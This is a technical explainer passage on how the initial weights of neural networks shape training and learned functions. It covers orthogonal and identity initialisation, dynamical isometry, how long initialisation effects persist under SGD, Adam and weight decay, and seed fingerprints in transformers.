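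The same drift makes untrained classifiers favour some classes. In a wide network with two classes, the probability that two inputs get different labels is the angle between them in the last hidden layer, divided by π. For two perpendicular inputs, this probability is 50 percent with no hidden layers, 24 percent after five ReLU layers without bias terms, and 10 percent after twenty. A deep network therefore assigns most inputs to the same class, and which class depends on the random draw of the weights. Francazi and colleagues called this "initial guessing bias" and showed that it depends on the activation function, pooling layers, depth and how the data are preprocessed. Untrained transformers favour certain tokens in a similar way.

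### Starting at or near the identity

If the input fades because every layer replaces it, one remedy is to keep passing the input along. Residual networks do this with skip connections, which made copying more likely in the one-image experiments.

Residual connections slow the drift. Suppose a network has twenty blocks, and each adds one ReLU layer's output to its input, with the output scaled so that its squared size is a twentieth of the input's. By the correlation formula, two perpendicular inputs then have a correlation of about 0.25 at the end, compared with 0.95 in a plain network of twenty layers. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) used this kind of scaling, dividing the initial weights of its residual layers by the square root of the number of such layers.

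Without the scaling, a skip connection can make the signal grow too large instead. If the block's output is as large as its input and unrelated to it, adding the two doubles the squared size of the signal. Twenty blocks then increase it about a million-fold. Either normalisation layers or a suitable initialisation can limit this growth.

The simplest fix is to set the last layer of every residual block to zero. Each block then adds nothing to its input at the start of training, so the whole stack is exactly the identity function and the correlation between inputs does not change. The units do not stay identical, because the earlier layers in the block still have random weights, which give the last layer a different gradient for each of its inputs. Once the last layer's weights have moved, the earlier layers begin to learn too.

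Fixup, which Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma published in 2019, combines this with smaller weights in the rest of the block. If a network has B blocks of m layers each, it starts from Kaiming weights and multiplies those in all but the last layer of each block by:

B^(−1/(2m − 2))

The factor is about 0.14 for 50 blocks of two layers and about 0.38 for 50 blocks of three layers, because two layers then share the reduction. Fixup also sets the network's output layer to zero and adds a few trainable scaling factors and bias terms. With this initialisation, residual networks of up to 10,000 layers could be trained without normalisation. ReZero (2020) is simpler. It multiplies each block's output by a single trainable number that starts at zero.

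A network without skip connections can start near the identity if its weight matrices are identity matrices. PyTorch's Dirac initialisation does the same for convolutions by giving each channel a filter with a single 1 at its centre, so that it copies its input. However, a ReLU removes negative values, so an identity layer followed by a ReLU copies only the positive part of its input. Widening a layer also adds channels whose incoming weights all start at zero. If their outgoing weights are zero too, these channels never receive a gradient.

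ZerO (2021) avoids this without random numbers. It uses identity matrices where a layer's input and output have the same size. Where a layer widens, it spreads the input over the additional channels with a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of 1s and −1s. IDInit (2025) instead pads non-square layers with repeated pieces of the identity matrix.

An identity start makes the copying task trivial. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting structure remains when transformers learn other tasks. A transformer's query and key weights determine how much each position in the input draws on every other position, and some schemes set these weights to produce a chosen pattern at the start. Mimetic initialisation (2023), for example, makes each position draw mainly on itself, which is close to an identity pattern.

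Ma and colleagues used patterns chosen to suit each task. In one test, the transformer had to tell whether two inputs were equal, but some combinations never appeared in training. With ordinary initialisation, it got every training case right and every unseen case wrong. Initialising the query and key weights with the right pattern made no difference, because training quickly overwrote it. When they put the same pattern in a separate trainable mask that acts directly on the attention scores, the transformer got every unseen case right.

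The results were less extreme for three-digit multiplication, where the transformers trained on 3 percent of all pairs. They answered 6.5 percent of new pairs correctly with ordinary initialisation, about 10 percent with either structured start, and 77.5 percent with the mask. The pattern was the same in each case, but training preserved it only when the pattern had its own weights.

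## What does an orthogonal start change?

In a single layer, orthogonal weights behave much like Gaussian weights of the same variance. They behave differently when many layers are stacked, because an orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, while a Gaussian layer does so only on average.

### Products of random matrices

A matrix can stretch vectors by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a suitable set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number of a pair and halves the second has singular values 2 and ½. An orthogonal matrix has singular values that are all 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of linear layers with orthogonal weights preserves lengths too.

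By contrast, when Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) multiplied random 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrices in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, most of the product's singular values shrank towards zero as they added matrices, and a few became very large. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give the exact distribution of the singular values for very wide layers, and the following figures come from their formula.

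| Gaussian layers | Largest singular value | Median singular value | Share of directions that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.19 | 22% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 0.001 | 10% |

After 20 layers, half of all directions have shrunk by a factor of 1,000 or more, and a small minority carry nearly all of the signal. The variance calculations behind Xavier and Kaiming initialisation don't reveal this, because the average squared singular value is 1 in every row.

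Gaussian layers also distort angles. After passing through them, two perpendicular inputs typically have a correlation of about ±√(depth/width), which is roughly ±0.4 for 20 layers of width 100. Orthogonal layers keep the correlation at exactly 0.

### Dynamical isometry

In a network with nonlinear units, the relevant matrix is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each output changes with each input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a very similar matrix, so the early layers get almost no information about the error along directions that the Jacobian shrinks to nearly zero. Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for the case in which nearly all of the Jacobian's singular values are close to 1.

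Dynamical isometry is a stricter condition than the edge of chaos, where χ₁ = 1 fixes only the average squared singular value. It also requires the individual singular values to be close to 1.

An ordinary ReLU network can't keep all the singular values of its input-output Jacobian close to 1. In a layer with orthogonal weights and a gain of √2, half of the units are inactive for a given input, so half of the layer's squared singular values are 0 and the other half are 2. They average 1, but none is close to 1. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because half of the units are inactive at any scale.

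Tanh, by contrast, leaves small values almost unchanged. Pennington and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a simplified version, hard tanh, which returns its input between −1 and 1 and clips anything beyond. If p is the share of units that do not clip, the variance of the squared singular values at the edge of chaos is:

- Gaussian weights: depth / p
- Orthogonal weights: depth × (1 − p) / p

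The same formulas cover ReLU, with p = ½. The table applies them to a 200-layer network. In the hard tanh row, the sums entering the units have a standard deviation of ¼, so only about one unit in 16,000 clips its input.

| Units | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 0 |
| Hard tanh | 200 | 0.013 |
| ReLU | 400 | 200 |

Dynamical isometry needs both orthogonal weights and units that stay close to linear. A ReLU network with orthogonal weights is about as badly conditioned as a linear network with Gaussian weights.

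### Faster training

Most of the evidence for orthogonal initialisation concerns training speed. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error grew with depth when the weights were drawn independently with the right variance, but levelled off when the weights were orthogonal. The difference was modest at around six layers, a typical depth at the time.

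A linear network has no bad local minima, so every initialisation scheme eventually reaches the same lowest training error, and an orthogonal start can only get it there faster. Every scheme also learns the same function if the data fully determine it. Otherwise, the learned function can still depend on the initial weights.

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) proved in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* that when a linear network starts with orthogonal weights, the width that guarantees efficient convergence does not depend on depth. With Gaussian weights, the required width grows in proportion to depth.

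Pennington and colleagues tested nonlinear networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. They averaged over 30 random draws and tuned the learning rate for each of four optimisers. The fastest network combined orthogonal weights with nearly linear tanh units, and it learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Because those networks also differ in unit type, comparing orthogonal and Gaussian weights with the same units better isolates the effect of the weights. Orthogonal weights clearly sped up learning with nearly linear tanh units, but made little difference with ReLU or less linear tanh units, as the theory predicts.

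In orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach 25 percent accuracy grew with the square root of depth, so quadrupling the depth doubled the number of steps. This threshold measures only early progress. Learning was fastest and test accuracy highest when the units were slightly nonlinear rather than as linear as possible. Slightly nonlinear units also preserved the isometry for longer during training.

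### Ten thousand convolutional layers

PyTorch makes the rows of a convolution's flattened weight matrix perpendicular, but this does not make the convolution preserve length. A single filter with three weights of 0.577 has length 1, as PyTorch requires, but it multiplies a uniform signal by 1.73 and an alternating one (1, −1, 1, −1) by −0.58.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, constructed orthogonal filters that preserve the length of any input. They trained a 4,000-layer tanh network on MNIST without skip connections or normalisation layers. With these initial filters, test accuracy exceeded 60 percent after one pass through the data and reached 95 percent after about seven. With Gaussian weights of the same variance, accuracy was still below 60 percent after about 60 passes.

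They also found that, in one case, the initial weights affected more than training speed. Orthogonally initialised networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with thousands of layers, but test accuracy fell as depth increased. It was about 70 percent at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one.

Xiao and colleagues traced this to blurring. If the weight variance is spread evenly over the filter, each random layer mixes neighbouring positions, and differences between positions fade. For a filter three positions wide on a ring of eight positions, their formula multiplies the slowest-fading pattern by about 0.80 at each layer, so about 2 parts in 100,000 of it remain after 50 layers.

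Their remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, puts a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of the filter and zeros everywhere else, so each position keeps its own information, rotated among the channels. With it they trained networks of up to 10,000 layers, which reached 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10. The number of passes needed did not depend on depth.

At least part of the gain in test accuracy came from where the weights sat in the filter rather than from orthogonality. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues used only Gaussian weights and moved the variance in steps from the centre of the filter to an even spread. The more evenly they spread it, the faster test accuracy fell with depth. But orthogonality seems to have mattered too, since evenly spread Gaussian weights gave less than 70 percent test accuracy at only 259 layers.

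A Delta-Orthogonal start would probably favour copying in the one-image task, because the network would already keep each pixel in place and would only have to undo the rotation of its channels. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers, so their experiments don't test this. They also found that test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, even though deeper networks could still be trained.

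### Why very wide networks learn the same function

In the kernel regime, the kernel K and the initial function together determine what a network learns. Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, proved that as width grows without limit, orthogonal and Gaussian initialisation give the same kernel, which stays constant during training, and the same distribution of initial functions. These results cover fully connected and convolutional networks, including those with ReLUs.

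The trained functions therefore have the same distribution too, including whatever remains of the initial function after training. An orthogonal network and a Gaussian network will still differ, but no more than two Gaussian networks with different random draws.

This is consistent with the table of singular values. The directions that a product of Gaussian matrices stretches or shrinks most depend on the random draw, and a given training image has little overlap with the few extreme ones. For any particular input, a Gaussian layer of width 1,000 preserves the squared length to within about 4.5 percent. With a fixed number of layers, these errors shrink toward zero as the width grows.

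Huang and colleagues found that the two schemes gave matching loss and accuracy curves in wide networks trained with small learning rates. They tested five tanh layers of 800 units on CIFAR-10 and nine ReLU layers of 1,600 units on MNIST, averaging over 30 draws.

The curves separated outside the kernel regime. With nearly linear tanh units, orthogonal networks reached 25 percent accuracy sooner, and their lead grew with the learning rate and with depth (50, 100 and 200 layers). In a network with 100 layers of 400 units, the orthogonal start also gave higher test accuracy after a 50,000-step run. But a network that learns faster is further along at any given step, so speed could still explain part of that gap.

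### When depth approaches width

The small errors of Gaussian layers add up if a network has nearly as many layers as units per layer. Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, calculated how much by measuring how far the squared values of two units in the same layer rise and fall together across many random draws. Zero means they vary independently. The table gives this normalised fluctuation, to leading order, at depth 20 and width 100.

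| Units | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2(depth − 1)/width = 0.38 | about −2/width = −0.02 |
| Tanh | Grows in proportion to depth | about −2/width = −0.02 |
| ReLU | 5(depth − 1)/width = 0.95 | (3 × depth − 5)/width = 0.55 |

A value of 0.38 means that the squared size of the whole layer varies from one draw to the next by well over half its average. The figure is negative for orthogonal linear layers because they fix the total length exactly, so if one unit's value is larger, the others must be slightly smaller. Orthogonal weights make tanh networks behave like linear ones in this respect. With ReLU, the fluctuation still grows with depth, but more slowly than with Gaussian weights.

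The kernel also fluctuates. In tanh networks with 30 hidden layers of 20 units, Day and colleagues found that its fluctuations were orders of magnitude larger under Gaussian weights than under orthogonal weights. The fluctuations under orthogonal weights levelled off after about 20 layers.

To see how this affects learning, they trained tanh networks with 1 to 50 hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent on squared error, so there was no SGD noise, and picked the point in each run with the lowest validation loss. Most of the networks were 30 units wide.

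Shallow networks trained at nearly the same speed under both schemes. Among deep networks, the orthogonal ones reached their lowest validation loss in fewer passes through the data. On MNIST, the loss curves of orthogonal networks deeper than about 20 layers almost coincided, while Gaussian networks kept getting slower with depth. The speedup was a modest factor, far smaller than the orders of magnitude in the 200-layer experiments.

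Orthogonal weights gave a lower test loss, but only by about 1 percent or a few percent. The best depth was the same for both schemes, three hidden layers on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, and at those depths they performed almost equally well. Orthogonal weights therefore mainly helped networks that were deeper than necessary. Each run stopped at its best validation loss, so the experiment also doesn't compare networks that fit the training data equally well.

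The loss function changed how much the initialisation scheme mattered. With cross-entropy and 30 hidden layers, the Gaussian network barely did better than guessing, while the orthogonal one learned but began to overfit after about 200 passes through the training data. With ReLU units and squared error, orthogonal weights helped slightly if at all. Most common initialisation experiments, including the copying task, use ReLU, so orthogonality alone probably explains little of any difference in their results.

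### Transformers without skip connections

Orthogonal weights have a new use in transformers without skip connections. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) wanted such models because the hidden values are easier to quantise (round to a few bits). In ordinary transformers, a few extreme values make rounding inaccurate.

The kurtosis calculation for sums of many weights explains the difference. When a dense matrix mixes d independent values, their excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian's 3) shrinks by a factor of about d. A skip connection also carries the unmixed values forward, including their extremes.

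Transformers without skip connections are hard to train, and an earlier method struggled beyond 12 layers. Ji and colleagues trained 24-layer models by combining orthogonal initialisation with a depth-dependent scaling of attention and optimisers that update each weight matrix as a whole, such as Shampoo. Their analysis suggests that orthogonal initialisation isn't enough on its own, because updates that treat each weight separately gradually destroy the near-orthogonal structure.

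The resulting models did slightly worse than ordinary transformers at full precision, but kept much more of their accuracy after coarse rounding. This is a lasting difference in the hidden values, not a gain in speed or full-precision generalisation. It comes from a combination of changes, one of which is the orthogonal start.

### Reinforcement learning

Orthogonal initialisation is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. OpenAI's Baselines code for PPO, a widely used algorithm from 2017, uses orthogonal initial weights with a gain of √2 in the hidden layers and 0.01 in the action output layer. These networks often have only two hidden layers, far too few for the singular values of the product of their weight matrices to matter much.

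The small gain may matter more than the orthogonality. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They recommended making the initial weights of the action layer 100 times smaller, and found that most initialisation schemes otherwise performed similarly. With small weights in that layer, the agent's first actions depend little on what it observes, so it starts exploring without a strong arbitrary preference.

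### Orthogonal weights without random numbers

An orthogonal matrix can be built without randomness. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, made nearly orthogonal weights from fixed patterns such as cosine waves, so every run starts from the same weights. When the training examples also came in a fixed order and the hardware operations were deterministic, separate runs on the same hardware produced identical trained networks.

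The motivation was that networks with similar overall scores can disagree about individual patients. Shkolnikov trained a classifier of heart rhythms with 20 random seeds and measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Under Kaiming initialisation, the overall score varied by 4.1 percentage points, but the score for trigeminy, a rare rhythm, varied by 30.9 points. With structured weights, the trigeminy score varied by 4.1 points, and the remaining variation came from the order of the examples.

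The test set contained only two cases of trigeminy, so ranking one patient differently could change the trigeminy score a lot. The range fell from 20.2 to 11.5 points for a rhythm with 14 test cases, and from 4.2 to 2.5 points for one with 77.

Average performance also improved significantly on the heart data, but not on seven standard medical image tasks. Four weight patterns gave statistically indistinguishable results. The comparison with Kaiming changed scale as well as weight pattern, because Shkolnikov shrank the last layer of each residual block to 0.01 of its usual size. Setting that factor to 0.42 instead lowered the AUC from 0.961 to 0.928, and leaving the layer at full size lowered it to 0.462, worse than guessing.

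## Does the effect survive ordinary training?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that were trained on very little data, trained with small steps, or so wide that their weights barely moved. Das and colleagues tested how much the size of the initial weights still matters as training becomes more ordinary.

### Training from 25 starting scales

The experiment trained ResNet-9, which has about 6.6 million weights, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The initial weights came from a Gaussian with variance σ²/fan-in, with 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. PyTorch's default corresponds to σ = 0.58, Kaiming to 1.41, and Xavier to 1 when fan-in equals fan-out. Each σ was combined with five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten networks for every combination, or 6,250 in total. Each network trained for 300 passes through the data with a low learning rate, starting at 0.001, and the version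 with the lowest validation loss was kept.

Their measure, initialisation memory, is the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the values of σ. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for two of the optimisers at a batch size of 128.

| Optimiser | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 85.0 | 72.7 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
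| Adam | 86.9 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 84.5 |

With plain SGD, the networks reached about 99.5 percent training accuracy or more at every σ, but their test accuracy differed by 26.5 points. Interpolating between the columns gives a test accuracy of about 72 percent for PyTorch's default and 65 percent for Kaiming, two schemes that people use in practice. Under Adam, this seven-point gap falls to about one point.

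Across all 25 scales, the gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, and 4.0 with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. Adam used no weight decay here, so weight decay can't be the reason it did better than SGD. Adding momentum to SGD cut the gap from 22.8 to 10.9 points at a batch size of 16 but barely helped at 128.

When Das and colleagues extended plain SGD training to 5,000 passes, the gap stayed almost the same, though they trained only one network per setting in this test. At a batch size of 128, Adam kept improving after it had fitted the training images. With the largest initial weights, its validation accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent after that point, while SGD's stayed at about 59 percent.

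Random flips and shifts of the training images reduced SGD's gap at that batch size to 18.9 points. The gap had a different cause in deeper networks, where much of it came from a failure to train. ResNet-56 had a gap of 24.2 points between the best and worst initialisation scales, but it fitted only 61 percent of its training images from the largest scale.

A standard, well-tuned recipe removed the gap. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, and flipped and shifted images, SGD reached 94.2 percent from both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5 after 200 passes through the training data at a batch size of 128. The comparison covered only these two extremes, but a large effect in between seems unlikely when the results at both ends agree so closely.

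### A quantity that slow training conserves

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a network of two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. With the input x = 1 and the target y = 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. The squares a² and b² therefore change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant.

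For example, if training starts at a = 1 and b = 6, the difference a² − b² is −35. Training ends when ab = 1, and the only such point it can reach is a ≈ 0.17, b ≈ 5.92. A start at a = b = 2 ends at a = b = 1 instead. Both networks fit the example, but the first still has the imbalance it started with.

This makes no difference to the function with one input, because the output is x in both cases, but it does with several inputs. The earlier model with output (p² − q²)x is the same network in other coordinates, because setting a = p + q and b = p − q gives ab = p² − q² and a² − b² = 4pq. In that model, the conserved product pq determined whether training on the input (2, 1) spread the weight over both inputs or put nearly all of it on the first.

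Three features of real training break the conservation.

One step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. At the starting point (1, 6), g is 10, so a step with η = 0.01 changes the imbalance from −35 to −34.65, and a step with η = 0.04 changes it to −29.4. As the loss reaches its minimum, g goes to zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. In SGD, the best value of ab varies between batches, so g keeps fluctuating and the imbalance keeps shrinking.

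**Weight decay.** It shrinks both weights by the same percentage, so the imbalance shrinks exponentially even after the network has fitted its data.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a and b no longer move at matching rates. The first step from (1, 6) with η = 0.01 changes the imbalance by about 0.10, compared with 0.35 for plain gradient descent. But lowering the learning rate tenfold cuts Adam's change tenfold and gradient descent's a hundredfold, so Adam changes the imbalance more when learning rates are low.

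Adam also needs noise to remove the imbalance completely. When it used the full data set at every step in this example, the imbalance stopped changing at about −27 because the gradient vanished once ab reached 1. With random batches, Adam brought the imbalance to zero.

This suggests measuring training by the accumulated strength of these effects, not by the number of passes through the training data. For SGD noise, this is the sum of the squared learning rate, η², over all steps, divided by the batch size. For weight decay, it is the decay strength times the sum of η. The table applies both formulas to SGD at a batch size of 128, ignoring momentum and the gradual lowering of the learning rate.

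| Training | Accumulated noise | Accumulated weight decay | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.001, 300 passes | 0.0007 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Rate 0.001, 5,000 passes | 0.012 | 0 | About 26 |
| Rate 0.01, decay 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 17.4 |
| Rate 0.01, decay 0.005 | 0.07 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Rate 0.1, no decay | 7.3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Tuned recipe | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The 5,000-pass run made little difference because its accumulated noise was tiny. Weight decay seems to cause most of the reduction in the gap, since noise alone left 8.1 points of it even at a high learning rate. In the two-weight model, an accumulated decay of 0.9 leaves about 15 percent of the imbalance, and a decay of 4.7 leaves less than 0.01 percent.

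The one-image copying experiments had neither batch noise nor weight decay. By this account, conditions were close to ideal for the initial weights to affect what the network learned, so the results provide little evidence about how much of that effect remains after training with a tuned recipe.

### How far the classifier result reaches

The study covers one data set and one family of networks. It varies only the scale of the weights, so it does not compare orthogonal with Gaussian weights or test different balances between layers. Das and colleagues present their formulas as a guide for real networks and do not claim to have proved that they hold there.

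Normalisation complicates the result more than the other limits do. All the networks used batch normalisation or a similar layer, which rescales each channel's values to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by 25 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each SGD step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Much of the gap under slow SGD may therefore arise because large initial weights act like an extremely low learning rate. Adam largely avoids this because it rescales the gradient.

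The leftover initial function and the drift towards a constant function both belong to networks without normalisation, and this study had none.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Networks with the same accuracy can compute different functions. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, examined this by training 20 convolutional networks from independent random weights on the same CIFAR-10 images and comparing their predictions.

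Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both training images and new ones. In a second experiment, every training image got a random label, the same one for all 20 networks. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly and agreed on the training images. On new images they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each became more confident. Across the random starts, the predictions for a given new image were spread evenly over the ten classes. Replacing the photographs with random pixels gave the same result.

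When the data follow a rule, networks with different initial weights seem to learn similar functions. Random labels follow no rule, so the data don't determine the answer for a new image, and the initial weights have far more influence on it. If the order of the training images also varied between runs, it would influence the answer too.

Even networks trained on true labels disagree somewhat. Attri and Guth cite earlier work showing that the disagreement rate between independently trained networks closely tracks their error rate on new data. If that holds for the tuned networks of Das and colleagues, two of them would give different answers for roughly 6 percent of test images, even though the starting scale had no visible effect on their accuracy.

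### Favourite tokens before training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Transformers Are Born Biased* shows that untrained transformers already favour certain tokens, which depend on the random draw of their weights. The researchers fed random sequences to transformers with random weights and recorded the token each model ranked first. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would rank any given token first 0.002 percent of the time.

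An untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights picked the same token for 6.35 percent of sequences of 1,024 tokens. With a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, it most often picked another token, for 10.2 percent of sequences. Both versions had the same embeddings, so the difference came from the other weights. A small model in the style of Meta's LLaMA-2 picked no token for more than 0.09 percent of sequences, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the architecture.

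The cause is similar to what makes ReLU layers drift towards a constant. A transformer alternates attention layers, which mix information between positions, with ordinary layers that process each position separately. The ordinary layers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Because GELU treats positive and negative values differently, it adds a shared component to the hidden values of unrelated inputs. In a single ReLU layer, the same asymmetry gives perpendicular inputs the correlation of 1/π calculated earlier.

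Attention then strengthens this shared component. With random weights, an attention layer roughly averages the positions before it. The shared component survives the average, while the components specific to each position mostly cancel. If 1/π of each position's squared length is shared, averaging T positions raises the correlation between two sequences to:

T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 positions this is 0.98, compared with 0.49 if a second ReLU layer follows instead. Real transformers have skip connections, which weaken the effect. In a 12-layer model, the average correlation between unrelated sequences was 0.46 with both kinds of layer, 0.25 without attention and about zero with attention alone.

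The model scores each token by how well its embedding lines up with the final hidden values. If those values point in nearly the same direction for every input, tokens whose embeddings lie in that direction always score well. In 100 random models, the shared direction predicted the favourite token 76 percent of the time.

### Identifying a model's seed after training

Training to predict real text should remove most of this preference, since a model that keeps guessing one arbitrary token has a high loss. *Transformers Are Born Biased* therefore looks for a trace of it one step before the output, in the last hidden layer. The paper correlates the hidden values of a model trained on OpenWebText, a collection of about ten billion tokens of web text, with those of the same model before training, on the same random inputs. The correlations were small, and their range overlapped with the range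 for a model with a different initialisation, but on average they were higher than that model's throughout training.

Their method for identifying models, SeedPrint, turns this into a statistical test. It feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the hidden dimensions with the highest average values in both. For each of these dimensions, it calculates how similarly the two models rank the inputs. It then tests whether these correlations are higher than those from random numbers, and classifies the models as related if the p-value (the probability of a result this strong by chance) is below 0.01.

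The researchers trained four 12-layer models from different seeds on the same data in the same order. Comparing each trained model with its own initial version gave p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006, while comparing it with another model's initial version gave 0.035 to 0.43. This design isolates the initial weights better than most seed studies, because a seed often also sets the order of the training data, as it did in Das and colleagues' experiments.

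The p-values show that the trace is detectable, but it could still be very weak, because a test with thousands of inputs can reliably detect even a very weak correlation. SeedPrint also recognised seven-billion-weight models derived from LLaMA-2, including one trained on 500 billion further tokens, by comparing them with the trained LLaMA-2. This shows that later training preserved what the first training run had produced, but not that anything survived from LLaMA-2's random initial weights.

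The trace may not affect what the network computes either. As with swapping units in a small network, shuffling a transformer's hidden dimensions along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. SeedPrint would classify the shuffled copy as unrelated to the original, because the high values would be in different dimensions. Nothing in training favours moving a high value from one dimension to another, so part of what SeedPrint detects could be an arbitrary labelling of the dimensions that was set by the initial weights and left in place by training.

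The text that models write is more direct evidence of the function they have learned. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) report in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that language models can be told apart by their output even if they trained on exactly the same data. Differences in size or optimisation settings can make the outputs distinguishable, and so can the random seed alone. This is evidence that randomness in training has a lasting effect, though not necessarily that the initial weights do.

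Das and colleagues also suggest that initialisation memory might matter most in language models. They cite PolyPythias (2025), a set of fifty pretraining runs, and a 2025 comparison of random seeds by Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel. Both compare different random draws from the same initialisation scheme, so neither would settle whether Xavier and Kaiming lead to different language models.

The seed findings are consistent with the classifier result, because weight decay and adaptive step sizes can bring networks with large and small initial weights to the same accuracy even if different random draws still lead to different final weights.

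The initial weights may also explain why many trained transformers, whatever their seed, attend strongly to the first token of a text even when it carries no useful information. *Transformers Are Born Biased* traces this tendency to the averaging in untrained attention layers. The average of i independent values has 1/i of their variance, so the first position, which averages only one value, has the highest variance. Scaling up the later positions relative to the first almost eliminated the tendency in a small model after 200,000 training steps, with little effect on its accuracy in predicting text. But the scaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the initial weights.

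### Named schemes after full training

Few studies directly compare the common schemes after full training, and several of those concern robustness, meaning how well a network withstands small changes to its input.

The clearest case is *FAR* (2020), which compared seven schemes, including PyTorch's default and the Gaussian and uniform versions of Xavier and Kaiming. All seven had similar accuracy, both on ordinary images and on images altered to fool the network. But they differed significantly in attributional robustness, which is how little the explanation of a prediction (a map of the pixels that mattered most) changes when the image changes slightly. Accuracy alone would miss both this difference and the disagreement between classifiers.

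Initialisation schemes can be expected to give different results in certified training, which aims to prove that no small change to an image can alter its label. One common method passes a range of possible values through the network. The range widens with the absolute sizes of the weights, because positive and negative weights can't cancel. Weights need a typical size of 1/√(fan-in) to keep the signal steady, so their absolute values add up to about √(fan-in), and the range widens greatly in wide layers. Kaiming's larger weights widen it more than Xavier's. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10 after 160 passes through the training data. With Kaiming, 68.07 percent of test images had no guarantee of a correct label, compared with 67.01 percent with Xavier. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for each scheme, the one-point gap is probably real,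 but it is small.

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports attacks on neural networks that classify papers in two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. Changing the scale of uniform and orthogonal initial weights affected how well the trained networks withstood the attacks, and the effect was larger for stronger attacks. This result again concerns the size of the weights, not the choice between schemes of equal variance.

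A comparison can also fail to test inductive bias at all. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) tried seven initialisation schemes with three optimisers on a tiny digit classifier, training it to resist altered images. In 19 of the 21 combinations, accuracy was exactly 11.35 percent. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so these networks evidently classified every image as a one. The two exceptions both used Adam, one with uniform weights (79 percent) and one with Gaussian Kaiming weights (20 percent). These results show which combinations could train such a small network, but not what the schemes favour once training works.

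### Starts that carry a bias on purpose

Researchers can also choose a bias and build it into the initial weights. Vision transformers are a natural place to try this. They cut an image into patches and let each patch use information from every other patch, so they lack convolutional networks' built-in preference for nearby pixels.

Impulse initialisation, by Zheng and colleagues (2025), sets the query and key weights so that each attention head initially attends to one fixed neighbour within a 3×3 block, which makes the untrained transformer act much like a convolution. Mimetic initialisation, the near-identity start described earlier, copies a pattern common in trained transformers. Ma and colleagues compared both with ordinary random weights in a small vision transformer, using three seeds and taking the highest accuracy reached during training. The last column shows results for their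 trainable mask, which here starts with the 3×3 pattern.

| Data set | Ordinary | Mimetic | Impulse | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet100 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 83.5 | 85.8 |

The structured initialisations helped most on CIFAR-100, by about two points, but the impulse initialisation did not help on ImageNet100, which has more and larger images. The benefit on the smaller data sets survived training, even though the attention patterns drifted away from their initial form. A better initialisation may simply lead training to a better solution early on. The gains are too small to be evidence that the final network computes a different kind of function.

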